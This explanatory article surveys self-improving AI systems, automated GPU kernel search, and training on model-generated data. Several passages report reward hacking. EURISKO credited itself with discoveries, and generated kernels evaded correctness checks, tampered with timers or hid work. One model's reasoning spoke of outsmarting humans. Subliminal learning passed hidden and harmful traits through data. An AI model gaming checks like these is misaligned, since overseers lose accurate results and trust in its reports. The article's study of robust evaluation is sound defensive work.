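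The SWE-bench search used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first agent did no better with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its crude tools were probably limiting its performance. The search found ways to view and edit parts of a file, learn from earlier attempts, and generate several solutions for a model to choose from. These are familiar engineering ideas. The best agent performed about as well as the leading open-source agent on SWE-bench, but worse than the best closed-source ones.

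An agent can score well on benchmarks and still work poorly in practice. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, says it has seen "self-modifications that pass benchmarks but fail in deployment".

### AIDE²

In July 2026, the company Weco presented AIDE², which rewrites an agent built for AI research rather than general coding. Weco's paper, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), describes two loops. In the inner loop, the research agent improves code for varied AI research and development tasks. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code to make it more efficient. The evaluation budget stays fixed, so a new version can't do better just by using more compute.

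One run lasted eight days without human intervention and produced seven successive improvements. Weco accepted each one only after it improved results on data the research agent never saw. This protects against programs raising their scores without getting better, a problem that has affected self-modifying programs from the start. 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese history of self-improving AI, describes EURISKO, a 1981 system that could rewrite its own problem-solving rules. One rule earned a nearly perfect score by adding its name to the list of rules credited with a discovery.

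AIDE² made 100 attempts to improve the agent and rejected about 90% of the proposed changes, according to *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026). On three benchmarks that the search had not used, the resulting agent beat the version that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The engineers' version was among the strongest agents on FML-Bench, a machine-learning research benchmark.

The three new benchmarks are better evidence than the held-out scores from the search. Although the agent could not see those scores, the outer loop used them repeatedly to choose winners, so some changes may have been kept by luck. The comparison of eight days with two years of human work is also less direct than it sounds, because AIDE² could build on language models and research methods that were not available when Weco's engineers began. Weco ran the comparison itself, and other groups have yet to reproduce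 it.

### Better agents and better improvers

AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine both produced better agents. For recursive self-improvement to compound, the new agents must also be better at improving agents. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), which describes another system that edits its own code, gives the hope of such compounding as a reason for the system's design.

Zhang and colleagues assume that agents that are better at coding are also better at improving agents, because editing an agent is itself a coding task. But *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports a mismatch between an agent's coding score and its potential to produce better agents. Its method therefore rates an agent by the scores of its descendants. For example, an agent that scores 35% and whose descendants average 45% would be a better parent than one that scores 40% and whose descendants average 38%. The history of the best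 Darwin Gödel Machine agent fits this mismatch, since two of its ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

Zhang and colleagues' main evidence comes from a version of the system in which the first agent made all the edits. That version's progress slowed early, and 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 gives its final SWE-bench score as 39.0%. The full system reached 50.0%. So the first agent could produce 19 of the 30 points of improvement, and the other 11 came when improved agents also did the editing.

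This suggests that some of the new agents were better improvers than the first one. But the first agent was deliberately simple, so it was easy to beat. Each SWE-bench run also takes about two weeks, so repeating the comparison often enough to rule out luck would take a long time. A version of the system that always edited its latest agent, instead of choosing one from the archive, also did worse than the full system. In that version, one bad edit could hold back all the later agents.

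The improved agents did not control the archive or the choice of parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes newer systems, including Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure for making changes. It reports that these systems improved performance in several domains. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* concludes that, in limited settings, some systems have improved how they produce later updates, but that no one has shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

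Weco tested the difference more directly. Its scale of self-improvement, as 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 describes it, has four levels:

| Level | What the system must show |
|---|---|
| 0 | It can run the improvement loop, but people make faster progress |
| 1 | Automated improvement is more cost-effective than human development |
| 2 | The improved agent is also a better improver |
| 3 | Progress keeps accelerating on the same budget |

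Weco claims only Level 1. To test for Level 2, it put an improved agent in charge of the outer loop. The search reached good results faster, but its best result was no better than before. Such an improver could make each search more efficient, but in this test it did not lead to stronger agents that could continue the improvement.

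## Searching for faster GPU kernels

Kernels suit automated search better than most parts of AI development. A few lines of code in PyTorch, the most widely used neural network library, already define the correct output. An evaluator can run a new kernel on the same inputs, compare the results and time it. AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel used to train Gemini this way. But correctness and speed are both harder to measure than they seem, and many of the largest claimed speedups were not real.

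### What makes a kernel fast

A GPU does its arithmetic on the chip, but most of its data sits in separate main memory. A kernel therefore needs at least as long as its arithmetic or its memory traffic, whichever takes longer:

shortest time = max(operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* calculates the minimum time an Nvidia H100 needs to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers. The multiplication takes about 137 billion operations, which the chip could finish in 0.14 milliseconds at its peak rate. Reading both matrices once and writing the result moves about 100 megabytes, which takes 0.03 milliseconds. No kernel can beat 0.14 milliseconds, a limit engineers call the speed of light. A lower reading means that the measurement is wrong or the kernel skipped some of the work.

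A kernel can only get close to the limit by reusing data. If it fetched a full row and a full column from main memory for every number in the result, it would move about 275 gigabytes and take 82 milliseconds. Tiling avoids most of this traffic by loading a block of each matrix into fast memory on the chip and using it for a whole block of results. With blocks of 128 × 128 results, the traffic falls to about 2 gigabytes, which takes 0.64 milliseconds, and caches shared between blocks reduce it further.

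Fusion combines several operations in one kernel, which reduces memory traffic between them. The activation function GELU, for example, takes seven simple steps. In the test version, PyTorch runs each step as a separate kernel, which reads its input from main memory and writes its result back. A fused kernel reads each number once, does all seven steps on the chip and writes the answer. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fused GELU kernel written by GPT-5.5 ran 8.5 times as fast as PyTorch.

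Lower precision can also make kernels faster. 16-bit numbers take up half as much memory as 32-bit ones, and Nvidia's GPUs have special units, Tensor Cores, that multiply low-precision matrices much faster, but the rounding errors are larger. Even at the same precision, adding numbers in a different order changes the result slightly. An evaluator therefore needs a tolerance loose enough to accept good kernels whose output differs slightly from PyTorch's, but tight enough to reject wrong ones.

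### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary search in which language models translated PyTorch code into CUDA, Nvidia's language for GPU programs, and then tried to make the CUDA code faster. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that within days an outside user found a flaw in the evaluation code that had let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

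Sakana AI confirmed the flaw and said the system had also found other weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. In a statement that the technology site Hackster added to its article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company apologized, said it had tightened the evaluation and promised a revised paper. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* quotes Ha telling Nikkei Asia that the real gain would be closer to "10% to 100%". At the top of that range, the kernels would be twice as fast as the originals.

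The benchmark was KernelBench, a Stanford collection of 250 PyTorch problems: 100 single operations, 100 chains of operations and 50 complete networks. Sakana AI's researchers later built a stricter one, robust-kbench, which tests kernels under more varied conditions and also covers backpropagation. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), which introduced robust-kbench, reports kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with false speedups of 50 to 120 times. Sakana AI's revised search still found faster kernels when it had more tries. The company now shows the paper's abstract on the web page where it had presented the AI CUDA Engineer.

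Some KernelBench problems would have given misleading results even for kernels that did the intended computation. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab found that dozens of them ran for only microseconds, so the time to launch a kernel could hide any difference in how fast the kernels themselves ran. It enlarged one such problem, raising its running time from 0.013 milliseconds to about 7. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had already dropped 43 problems from its own tests, in some cases because the outputs were close to zero or barely changed with the inputs.

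### Single attempts under stricter rules

Zhang and colleagues at Meta and Stanford tested seven leading models on KernelBench in May 2026. Each model made five independent attempts at every problem, with no chance to compile, test or revise its code, and only the fastest correct kernel counted. Under the original rules, GPT-5.5's kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. After two corrections, the figure fell to 0.88, so they were slower than PyTorch on average. The other models scored between 0.47 and 0.80. These averages are geometric means, so a kernel twice as fast as PyTorch cancels out one half as fast.

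The first correction was a more realistic baseline. By default, PyTorch doesn't use Tensor Cores to multiply matrices of 32-bit numbers. A one-line setting, TF32, lets it use them, with slightly more rounding. A generated kernel that only turns this on looks much faster than default PyTorch, but anyone using PyTorch could have done the same.

The second correction added hidden tests that multiplied the original inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1. Some kernels had worked only on values like those in the visible test. Others contained ordinary numerical mistakes that became serious when the inputs were larger or smaller.

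| GPT-5.5's kernels | Original rules | One correction | Both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.37 | 1.17 (hidden tests) | 0.90 |
| Chains of operations | 1.67 | 0.88 (faster baseline) | 0.85 |

For chains, which often include a matrix multiplication, the faster baseline accounts for nearly all of the drop. For single operations, the baseline and the hidden tests both contribute. Across all 250 problems, the faster baseline cut at least one model's speedup by half or more on 21.2%, and at least one model's kernel failed the hidden tests on another 11.6%. Both happened on a further 2.4%.

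GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems, mostly operations like GELU with a lot of memory traffic and little arithmetic. It also did much better with 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default. Its 16-bit kernels for chains of operations were 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch's, even with the hidden tests.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to fusion, which can explain only part of it. Matrix multiplication takes half as long with 16-bit numbers, so the memory traffic that fusion saves is a larger share of the total time. But in their main example, fusion could save at most 0.15 milliseconds out of 0.95 with 32-bit numbers and 0.15 out of 0.55 with 16-bit numbers, which would allow speedups of about 1.2 and 1.4. The measured speedups were 0.21 (a slowdown) and 1.70.

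The corrected baseline was still fairly easy to beat in one respect, because it ran without torch.compile, PyTorch's own compiler, which fuses many operations automatically. The researchers left it off because it doesn't work on every problem.

### Agents that search

A kernel can beat PyTorch and still use only a fraction of what the hardware can do. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, therefore score kernels against the speed of light. Their benchmark, which Nvidia released in March 2026, has 235 problems taken from 124 AI models and runs on Nvidia's B200 GPU. The score is

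score = (B − L) / ((K − L) + (B − L))

where K is the kernel's time, B is the baseline's time and L is the speed-of-light limit. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 100 scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that reaches the limit scores 1.

The baseline is stronger than ordinary PyTorch code. Nvidia had AI agents optimize each problem over several rounds, with later agents building on earlier solutions. It then kept the fastest valid version. But the agents could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages, so they could not write their own low-level kernels.

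During this work, automatic checks and a language-model reviewer rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%:

| Reason for rejection | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|
| Lower numerical precision than the problem required | 6.4% |
| Interference with the timing code | 3.3% |
| Work that the timer did not cover | 2.5% |
| Reuse of earlier results | 1.6% |
| Other reasons | about 0.7% |

These failures can do more damage than their rate suggests, because a search keeps whatever appears fastest.

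Several companies have since run search systems on the benchmark, including Recursive and the code-editor company Cursor, whose agents worked on all 235 problems with 27 GPUs. In November 2026, a system from Amazon took first place on all three public leaderboards it had entered. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang et al., 2026) describes how it works. Like AlphaEvolve, the system keeps an archive for each problem, which in this case holds every correct kernel. A language model controller reads the archive, picks a kernel to improve or asks for a new design, and writes one suggestion. Another agent then carries out the suggestion and tests the result.

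The search started with only the PyTorch definition of each problem, and the agents never saw their official scores. More than a thousand agents ran at once, all using Claude Opus 5.5. The benchmark's site accepted a kernel as correct for each of the 235 problems. On the 209 problems of the three leaderboards, Amazon's kernels were on average 4.40 times as fast as the baseline, as timed by the site. They were the fastest submitted on 89 problems and slower than the baseline on two. Amazon's lead is narrow, since other teams had briefly overtaken it on all three boards in the preceding weeks.

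The individual steps look like the work of a human kernel engineer. On one attention problem, the best kernel so far was 12.9 times as fast as the baseline. Meanwhile, the controller had asked for a complete rewrite of the attention step in a slower kernel, and the first version was only 1.5 times as fast as the baseline. The next agent traced the low speed to a shortage of registers, the chip's fastest storage, and raised the speedup to 7.1 times. A third agent moved the new attention code into the leading kernel and reached a speedup of 14.0 times. The search eventually reached 27.4 times.

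A search that kept only the fastest kernel would have discarded the rewrite. But the best kernel that did not descend from it still reached 24.9, so in this case keeping the rewrite improved the result by about 10%. Across all problems, about a third of the final kernels had an ancestor that was at least 10% slower than the fastest kernel at the time the search built on it.

### Why the two results fit together

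GPT-5.5's kernels were slower than PyTorch, while Amazon's were more than four times as fast as a baseline built on optimized PyTorch code. The main reason is probably that Amazon's agents could measure and revise their work, whereas GPT-5.5 had to write each kernel without running it. The attention kernel described above took 270 successive steps. Amazon also used a newer model.

The baselines differ too. Much of KernelBench depends on 32-bit matrix multiplication, for which Nvidia's libraries are already very fast. Many SOL-ExecBench problems combine several operations or use new low-precision formats, and no library has a kernel for them that makes full use of the B200. The results agree where the two benchmarks overlap, since matrix multiplication and similar work was among Amazon's weakest categories. Amazon averaged 0.77 there, compared with 0.89 on problems that route data among subnetworks.

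A kernel's reported speedup can depend greatly on the baseline. Amazon's kernels were 11.2 times as fast as torch.compile, but about 4.5 times as fast as Nvidia's baseline at the same date. Most of the difference is because torch.compile is slower than Nvidia's baseline, and the rest is because Amazon's GPUs ran at a higher clock speed than the official ones.

Feedback alone does not guarantee a speedup. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) gave the small model GPT-5-mini the same number of iterations under three conditions. Its kernels ran at 0.40 times PyTorch's speed when it wrote low-level code, and at 1.27 times when it used a simpler programming language made for the task. Adding estimates of how far the kernels were from the hardware's theoretical maximum speed raised this to 1.56 times.

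Amazon found no such benefit from reference material. In a test on 233 problems, agents forced to consult documentation achieved final speedups about 2% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The results of the two experiments may differ because a stronger model needs less help, but the experiments also provided different kinds of help.

None of these figures is a speedup for a whole AI model. Qu and colleagues have not yet tested their kernels in a complete system and expect smaller gains there, because such systems already use well-tuned kernels. The gain will also depend on how much of the total time each kernel takes, as with AlphaEvolve's kernel.

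### Measurements limit the search

An agent needs a GPU to itself while it times a kernel, since other work on the chip would distort the result. Early in Amazon's run, agents had reserved every GPU, and about five requests were waiting for each GPU. But the GPUs were busy only 13% of the time, because each reservation also covered compiling the code and starting up. More agents would have made the queue longer without producing more measurements.

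Amazon moved compilation out of the reserved time and cut the startup from 12–15 seconds to milliseconds. With the same GPUs and the same number of agent slots, the system then evaluated 3.6 times as many kernels per hour. Qu and colleagues conclude that the rate of reliable measurements, not the number of agents, limits this kind of search. This is plausible, but they made several changes at once and did not test it directly by varying the number of agents.

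Their comparison with a conventional tree search supports it. In this version, a fixed formula replaced the language-model controller and chose which kernel to build on:

priority = speed / best speed + 0.7 × √(ln(n + 1) / (c + 1))

Here n is the number of kernels in the archive and c is the number of direct descendants the kernel has. The formula, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's selection rule, favors high scores and few descendants. With 99 kernels in the archive, the fastest one has a priority of 1.50 if it has eight descendants. A kernel that is 60% as fast but has none gets 2.10, so the search tries it first.

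Each method had 24 hours per problem, and the language-model controller found the faster kernel on 35 of 38 problems. It also made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. When the researchers compared equal numbers of attempts, the controller found the faster kernel on only 15 problems and the slower one on 23.

The controller's advantage therefore came from keeping the agents busy. The tree search waited for every agent in a batch to finish before starting the next batch, and its settings left some agents idle. A version of the tree search that started a new attempt as soon as an agent became free might have done as well as the controller, using a one-line formula. Amazon ran this comparison once, on an early version of the system.

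The first 2% of the kernels the system evaluated brought 81% of the total gain in score, and the rest mainly decided close contests for first place.

### Stronger checks

Amazon's kernels have a median length of about 7,000 lines, far too long for people to review as fast as the agents write them, so the team relied on automatic checks that the agents could not change. These checks ran each new leading kernel on extreme values and on input sizes that the benchmark doesn't include, and looked for code that gained speed without doing the work. The search did produce invalid speedups, and the team added new checks as it found them. For a time, the team's own scoring program also mistakenly accepted some kernels that had run only part of the test.

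Strict checking didn't always make the final kernel slower. On one problem, the fastest early kernel was 5.7 times as fast as the baseline but gave wrong answers on some of the extra sizes. Fixing it reduced the speedup to 4.2 times, but further search starting from the corrected kernel raised it to 15.2 times.

Few other systems check as much. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested six validators, the programs that accept or reject a generated kernel. It checked whether each of 716 kernels gave correct outputs, did its own work instead of calling a forbidden library, and reported its full running time. It reached a verdict on 569 of them. Among these, between 51.7% and 66.9% of the kernels that a validator had accepted failed the audit, depending on the validator.

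Most of these failures were violations of the researchers' own policy on library use. Someone who just wants a fast program may not mind a library call, but it matters in a benchmark or training reward that is supposed to measure how well a model writes kernels. On the two main collections, the audit found wrong outputs in only 4% to 10% of the accepted kernels. The validators also wrongly rejected 5% to 12% of the kernels that passed the audit.

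The audit found no timing violations, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because it missed the one example of hidden work that the researchers had planted. Human reviewers examined 120 of the kernels without seeing the audit's verdicts. By their standards, the audit caught an estimated 96% of the bad kernels but passed only 63% of the good ones, partly because the reviewers allowed openly declared library use.

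Stricter checking also leaves more tasks without an approved kernel. On a fixed set of 232 tasks, the six validators approved a kernel for 40% to 91% of the tasks, and reviewers considered 15% to 41% of the selected kernels unacceptable. A stricter check based on the audit approved a kernel for only 27% of the tasks, and at most two of the 62 kernels it selected were unacceptable.

Formal verification would go further by proving that a kernel is correct for every permitted input. Li and colleagues cite tools that check whether parallel threads interfere with one another, or whether two kernels compute the same function. Amazon's team found no tool that could model the B200's newest matrix instructions. The best candidate would have covered about 16% of the problems. About three-quarters of Amazon's final kernels contain those matrix instructions, so current tools often can't verify the code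 that most needs a proof.

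## Training data written and selected by models

A kernel search keeps the programs that pass its evaluator but leaves the language model that wrote them unchanged. Training the model on the outputs that pass can improve the model too. It can learn which of its outputs are good, even though it was already able to write them.

### Why a model can learn from its own output

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, multiplying prime factors to check them is much easier than finding the factors of a large number. A model that solves a certain kind of problem on one attempt in ten has a 96% chance of finding at least one correct solution in 30 attempts. If an evaluator can pick out that solution, training the model on it makes the model more likely to solve similar problems on its first attempt. The new information comes from the evaluator, and the extra attempts require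 more compute.

DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero is the clearest example. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, along with an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search uses the network to explore many possible continuations, and it usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Training then shifts the network's move probabilities toward those produced by the search, and its estimate of the winner toward the actual result of the game. If the network gives a move a probability of 10% and the search gives it 60%, training raises the network's probability for that move. Later searches use the improved network and so find even better moves.

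AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counts it and its predecessor AlphaGo among the first systems to reach superhuman performance at Go. Self-play works so well in Go because the rules determine the winner without error and with very little computation, however strong the players become.

Few language tasks have such a good evaluator, and even a small error rate matters when most candidates are wrong. If a generator is right with probability p, and the evaluator accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, then

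share of accepted answers that are right = a · p / (a · p + b · (1 − p))

With an evaluator that accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, 1,000 answers give these results:

| Generator is right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 20% of the time | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| 2% of the time | 19 | 49 | 28% |

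Harder tasks need better evaluators because the generator is right less often. With the weakest generator, the evaluator would have to accept only 0.4% of wrong answers, instead of 5%, for 83% of accepted answers to be correct. Keeping the original evaluator and adding an independent one of the same accuracy would raise that share from 28% to 88%. A second copy of the same model would help much less, because the two copies tend to make the same mistakes.

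### Generate and filter

*STaR* (2022) applied this idea to reasoning in language models. It needs questions and their correct answers, but not worked solutions. The model writes its reasoning and an answer to each question, and the system keeps the reasoning that led to a correct answer. When the model fails, the system shows it the correct answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it. The system then fine-tunes the model on both kinds of reasoning and repeats the process. This substantially improved performance on symbolic and everyday reasoning.

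The first round works only if the model already does better than chance. GPT-2, for example, could not get started even on arithmetic. The filter checks only the answer, so bad reasoning can pass if it reaches the right answer by luck. If a model reasons soundly on 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions and guesses on the other 80, it will get about 40 of those guesses right, so two-thirds of the accepted solutions will contain bad reasoning. If each guess had only a 1% chance of being right, that share would be about 4%.

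Another drawback is worse calibration, meaning that a model's confidence matches its accuracy less well. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as a baseline, describes STaR as putting accuracy first and often making calibration much worse.

Later methods kept the basic loop. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) cites studies in which each doubling of the filtered data raised accuracy by about the same number of points. Other systems use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers directly. Zhao and colleagues trace this work from STaR to OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, and they describe o1 as one of the first models to apply the idea at scale. The approach is therefore already part of mainstream AI development.

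*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset of model-generated data worked much better than the unfiltered data and, in some settings, better than the full human-written dataset. Models can also help select human text, as ASI-Evolve did when it developed ways to clean training data.

### Models that set their own tasks

STaR still needs people to supply questions and answers. In Absolute Zero, a language model invents programming tasks, and a Python interpreter supplies the answers. Each task hides a program's output, its input or the program itself, so the model must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs.

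The same model proposes and solves the tasks. When it proposes a program and an input, the system runs the program twice to check that it works and gives the same output both times. The model then tries to solve the task several times. If it succeeds on a share s of its attempts, the reward for proposing the task is

reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

A task earns a reward of 0.875 if the model solves it once in eight attempts, and 0.125 if the model solves it seven times. Tasks that the model always or never solves earn nothing, because it can learn little from them. The reward for solving a task depends only on whether the answer is correct.

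Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model this way. Its average score rose from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics benchmarks and from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding benchmarks. The average of the two final scores was 50.4%, compared with 48.6% for ORZ, the best similar model trained on human-made tasks. But ORZ started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B instead of the coding version. Absolute Zero reached only 46.8% when it also started from the general version. The self-made tasks were therefore competitive with human-made ones, but this comparison doesn't show that they were better.

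The researchers used the general version to test which parts of the method mattered:

| Version | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Full method | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Model not trained to propose tasks | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| No earlier tasks shown as examples | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| No program-writing tasks | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Only output-prediction tasks | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |

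Learning to propose tasks contributed 1.4 of the 7 points gained. A varied supply of tasks mattered more, and part of that variety came from the three task types people chose.

Larger models gained more. The coding versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. In its reasoning, a version based on Llama 3.1 and also trained on code wrote of aiming to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues took this as a sign that such systems still need oversight.

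R-Zero extends the approach to mathematics questions without an interpreter to check the answers. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, made two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If a share s of the answers agrees with the label, the Challenger's reward is

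reward = 1 − 2 · |s − 0.5|, minus a penalty for similar questions in the same batch

A question scores 1 before the penalty if five of ten answers agree, and 0.2 if nine agree. The system then generates 8,000 questions, keeps those with three to seven matching answers, and trains the Solver to give the majority answer. The two models take turns training.

Qwen3-4B's average mathematics score rose from 42.6% to 49.9%, a gain of 7.4 points, although the abstract gives 6.5. Its score on general reasoning tests rose from 26.3% to 31.2%. With an untrained Challenger, the mathematics score rose only to 45.0%, so training the Challenger accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. For the 8-billion-parameter version, this training accounted for about a third.

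R-Zero controls question quality with a repetition penalty and a filter, and both helped. In a separate test, the full method scored 49.1% on mathematics, compared with 45.8% without the repetition penalty and 47.4% without the filter. Without the filter, the general reasoning score was 26.7%, only slightly higher than before training.

### Why self-set tasks stop helping

R-Zero's improvement did not last. The 0.6-billion-parameter model reached its best score in the first round and then got worse, while the 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds before declining.

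One reason is that majority voting measures agreement rather than truth. As the Challenger's questions became harder, the share of correct labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, according to VentureBeat. As in the filter arithmetic, a weaker generator produces worse data even if the filter stays the same. The problem is more serious here because the generator and the evaluator are the same model, so a mistake that the Solver makes on most attempts becomes the label.

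Some questions have no correct answer. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) used GPT-5.6-Sol to examine 200 questions from each of five R-Zero rounds and found that a growing share were invalid. The agreement filter increased the share of invalid questions in the training data, although Huang and colleagues had expected it to remove many ambiguous ones. This is probably because badly posed questions produce scattered answers, so they look suitably difficult. The filter can still be useful overall, because it also removes questions that are too easy.

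To test whether invalid questions do harm, the same study trained a model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid. It trained another copy on the same set after GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired the invalid ones while trying to preserve their difficulty. The comparison indicated that invalid questions contribute to the Solver's decline.

The questions a model writes can also lose variety. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares only the wording of questions within one batch, so the Challenger can repeat old questions in later rounds or reword a familiar problem. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls this a "diversity illusion", because the questions look different but exercise the same skills.

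Absolute Zero avoids false labels by running the code, but its proposer can still drift toward trivial or impossible tasks. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* describes both methods and their relatives as usually improving fast at first, then becoming unstable. Chen and colleagues cite a systematic study that found self-play lasts only when the data entering training are well controlled and the reward is tied to something outside the model. Self-play normally collapses if either condition fails.

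*J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that evolves along with the challenger and the solver. This may catch some bad questions, but a judge trained without outside information could share the solver's mistakes.

### A model that writes its own fine-tuning data

SEAL trains a model to rewrite new information in a form it can learn from well. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B short factual passages and asked it to list what followed from them. In the inner loop, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on each list and tested the copy on questions about the passage, without showing it the passage. In the outer loop, they trained the model to write more lists like those that led to the best answers.

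This is another form of generate and filter, in which the evaluator tests how much a model learns from a text rather than whether the text is correct. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a "self-edit" could in principle be any code that changes the system. But SEAL limits self-edits to training data and settings such as the learning rate, and people choose the procedure that applies them.

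| Training text | Correct answers after one passage | Correct answers after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own text, before SEAL training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and text written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

With one passage, SEAL training added 7.3 points and made the small model's text about as good as GPT-4.1's. With 200 passages, the model's text was better than GPT-4.1's even before SEAL training, which added another 2.8 points. Most of the gain in the 200-passage test therefore came from rewriting the passages rather than from SEAL training. The new facts still came from human text.

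A second test used visual puzzles, for which SEAL chose data transformations and training settings. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, up from 20% before SEAL training. But the test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers selected because a small model could solve them with the right settings. A configuration designed by people solved all eight.

The outer loop uses a lot of compute because every candidate text requires fine-tuning and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. The passage experiment used two rounds of 50 passages with five candidates each, or 500 tests, which would take four to six hours if run one after another. SEAL also needs questions for every training passage, and it gradually forgets earlier passages as it learns new ones.

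### Model collapse

Repeated training on generated data can also make a model worse, an effect called model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes two stages. The model first loses rare kinds of data, and later its outputs no longer reflect the variety of the original data.

Sampling alone can cause the first stage. If a fact appears in 1% of documents, a random sample of 100 documents has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model trained only on a sample without the fact never encounters it, and neither does any later model trained only on that model's output.

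The outcome depends heavily on whether generated data replace the original data or add to them. Suppose each model estimates an average from a batch of noisy measurements and then generates the next batch around its estimate. Let the expected squared error from one real batch be 1. If each new batch replaces the last, every round adds another unit of error:

error after k rounds = k

If the batches accumulate, the newest batch makes up only 1/k of the data in round k, so its noise has less influence:

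error after k rounds = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k², which stays below 1.65

After 100 rounds, the error is 100 if each round's new data replaces the old data and about 1.6 if the data accumulates. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) concludes that accumulation avoids collapse rather than just delaying it. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that this holds for sufficiently well-behaved models but has exceptions.

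*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that mixing real and generated data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the generated share shrinks toward zero. It also finds that larger models generally degrade more when the generated data differ substantially from the real data. *Position* (2025), a review of the dispute, rejects the conclusion that collapse is inevitable without a lasting share of real data.

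Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. In the example above, 100 batches of real data would reduce the error to 0.01. Accumulating generated batches keeps the error from growing without limit, but is still far worse than collecting more real data. This result will reassure people who worry about models becoming useless, but not those who hope that generated data can replace new human data.

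The example also has no evaluator, so each generated batch contains only the previous model's estimate plus noise and can't correct that estimate. A working evaluator adds outside information, so these results don't rule out lasting gains from well-filtered data.

### Subliminal learning

Generated data can also pass on traits that no one can see in the text. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the standard experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats, then ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard every response that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining sequences and ask it for its favorite animal. The student names cats more often than before,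 although nothing in the fine-tuning data mentioned animals.

In their own experiments, Nief and colleagues trained student models on 10,000 such examples. When the teacher had a preference for wolves, the share of the students' answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% under the model's usual instructions. Such training can also transfer harmful behavior. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect also occurs when the training data is code or written reasoning.

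*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyzes a simpler version. The teacher is a small network that learns to recognize handwritten digits but also has extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student starts with the teacher's initial weights and is trained only to copy those extra outputs on random noise. It learns to recognize digits without seeing any digits or labels.

A theorem explains why a shared starting point matters. Suppose training moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. On unrelated inputs, its outputs then differ from the untrained student's by about JΔ, where J measures how much each output changes with each parameter. One gradient step to reduce the squared difference moves the student by

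δ = η · JᵀJΔ, so δ · Δ = η · |JΔ|² ≥ 0

Here η is the learning rate. The student's step can't point away from the teacher's change, and it points partly in the same direction whenever the outputs differ.

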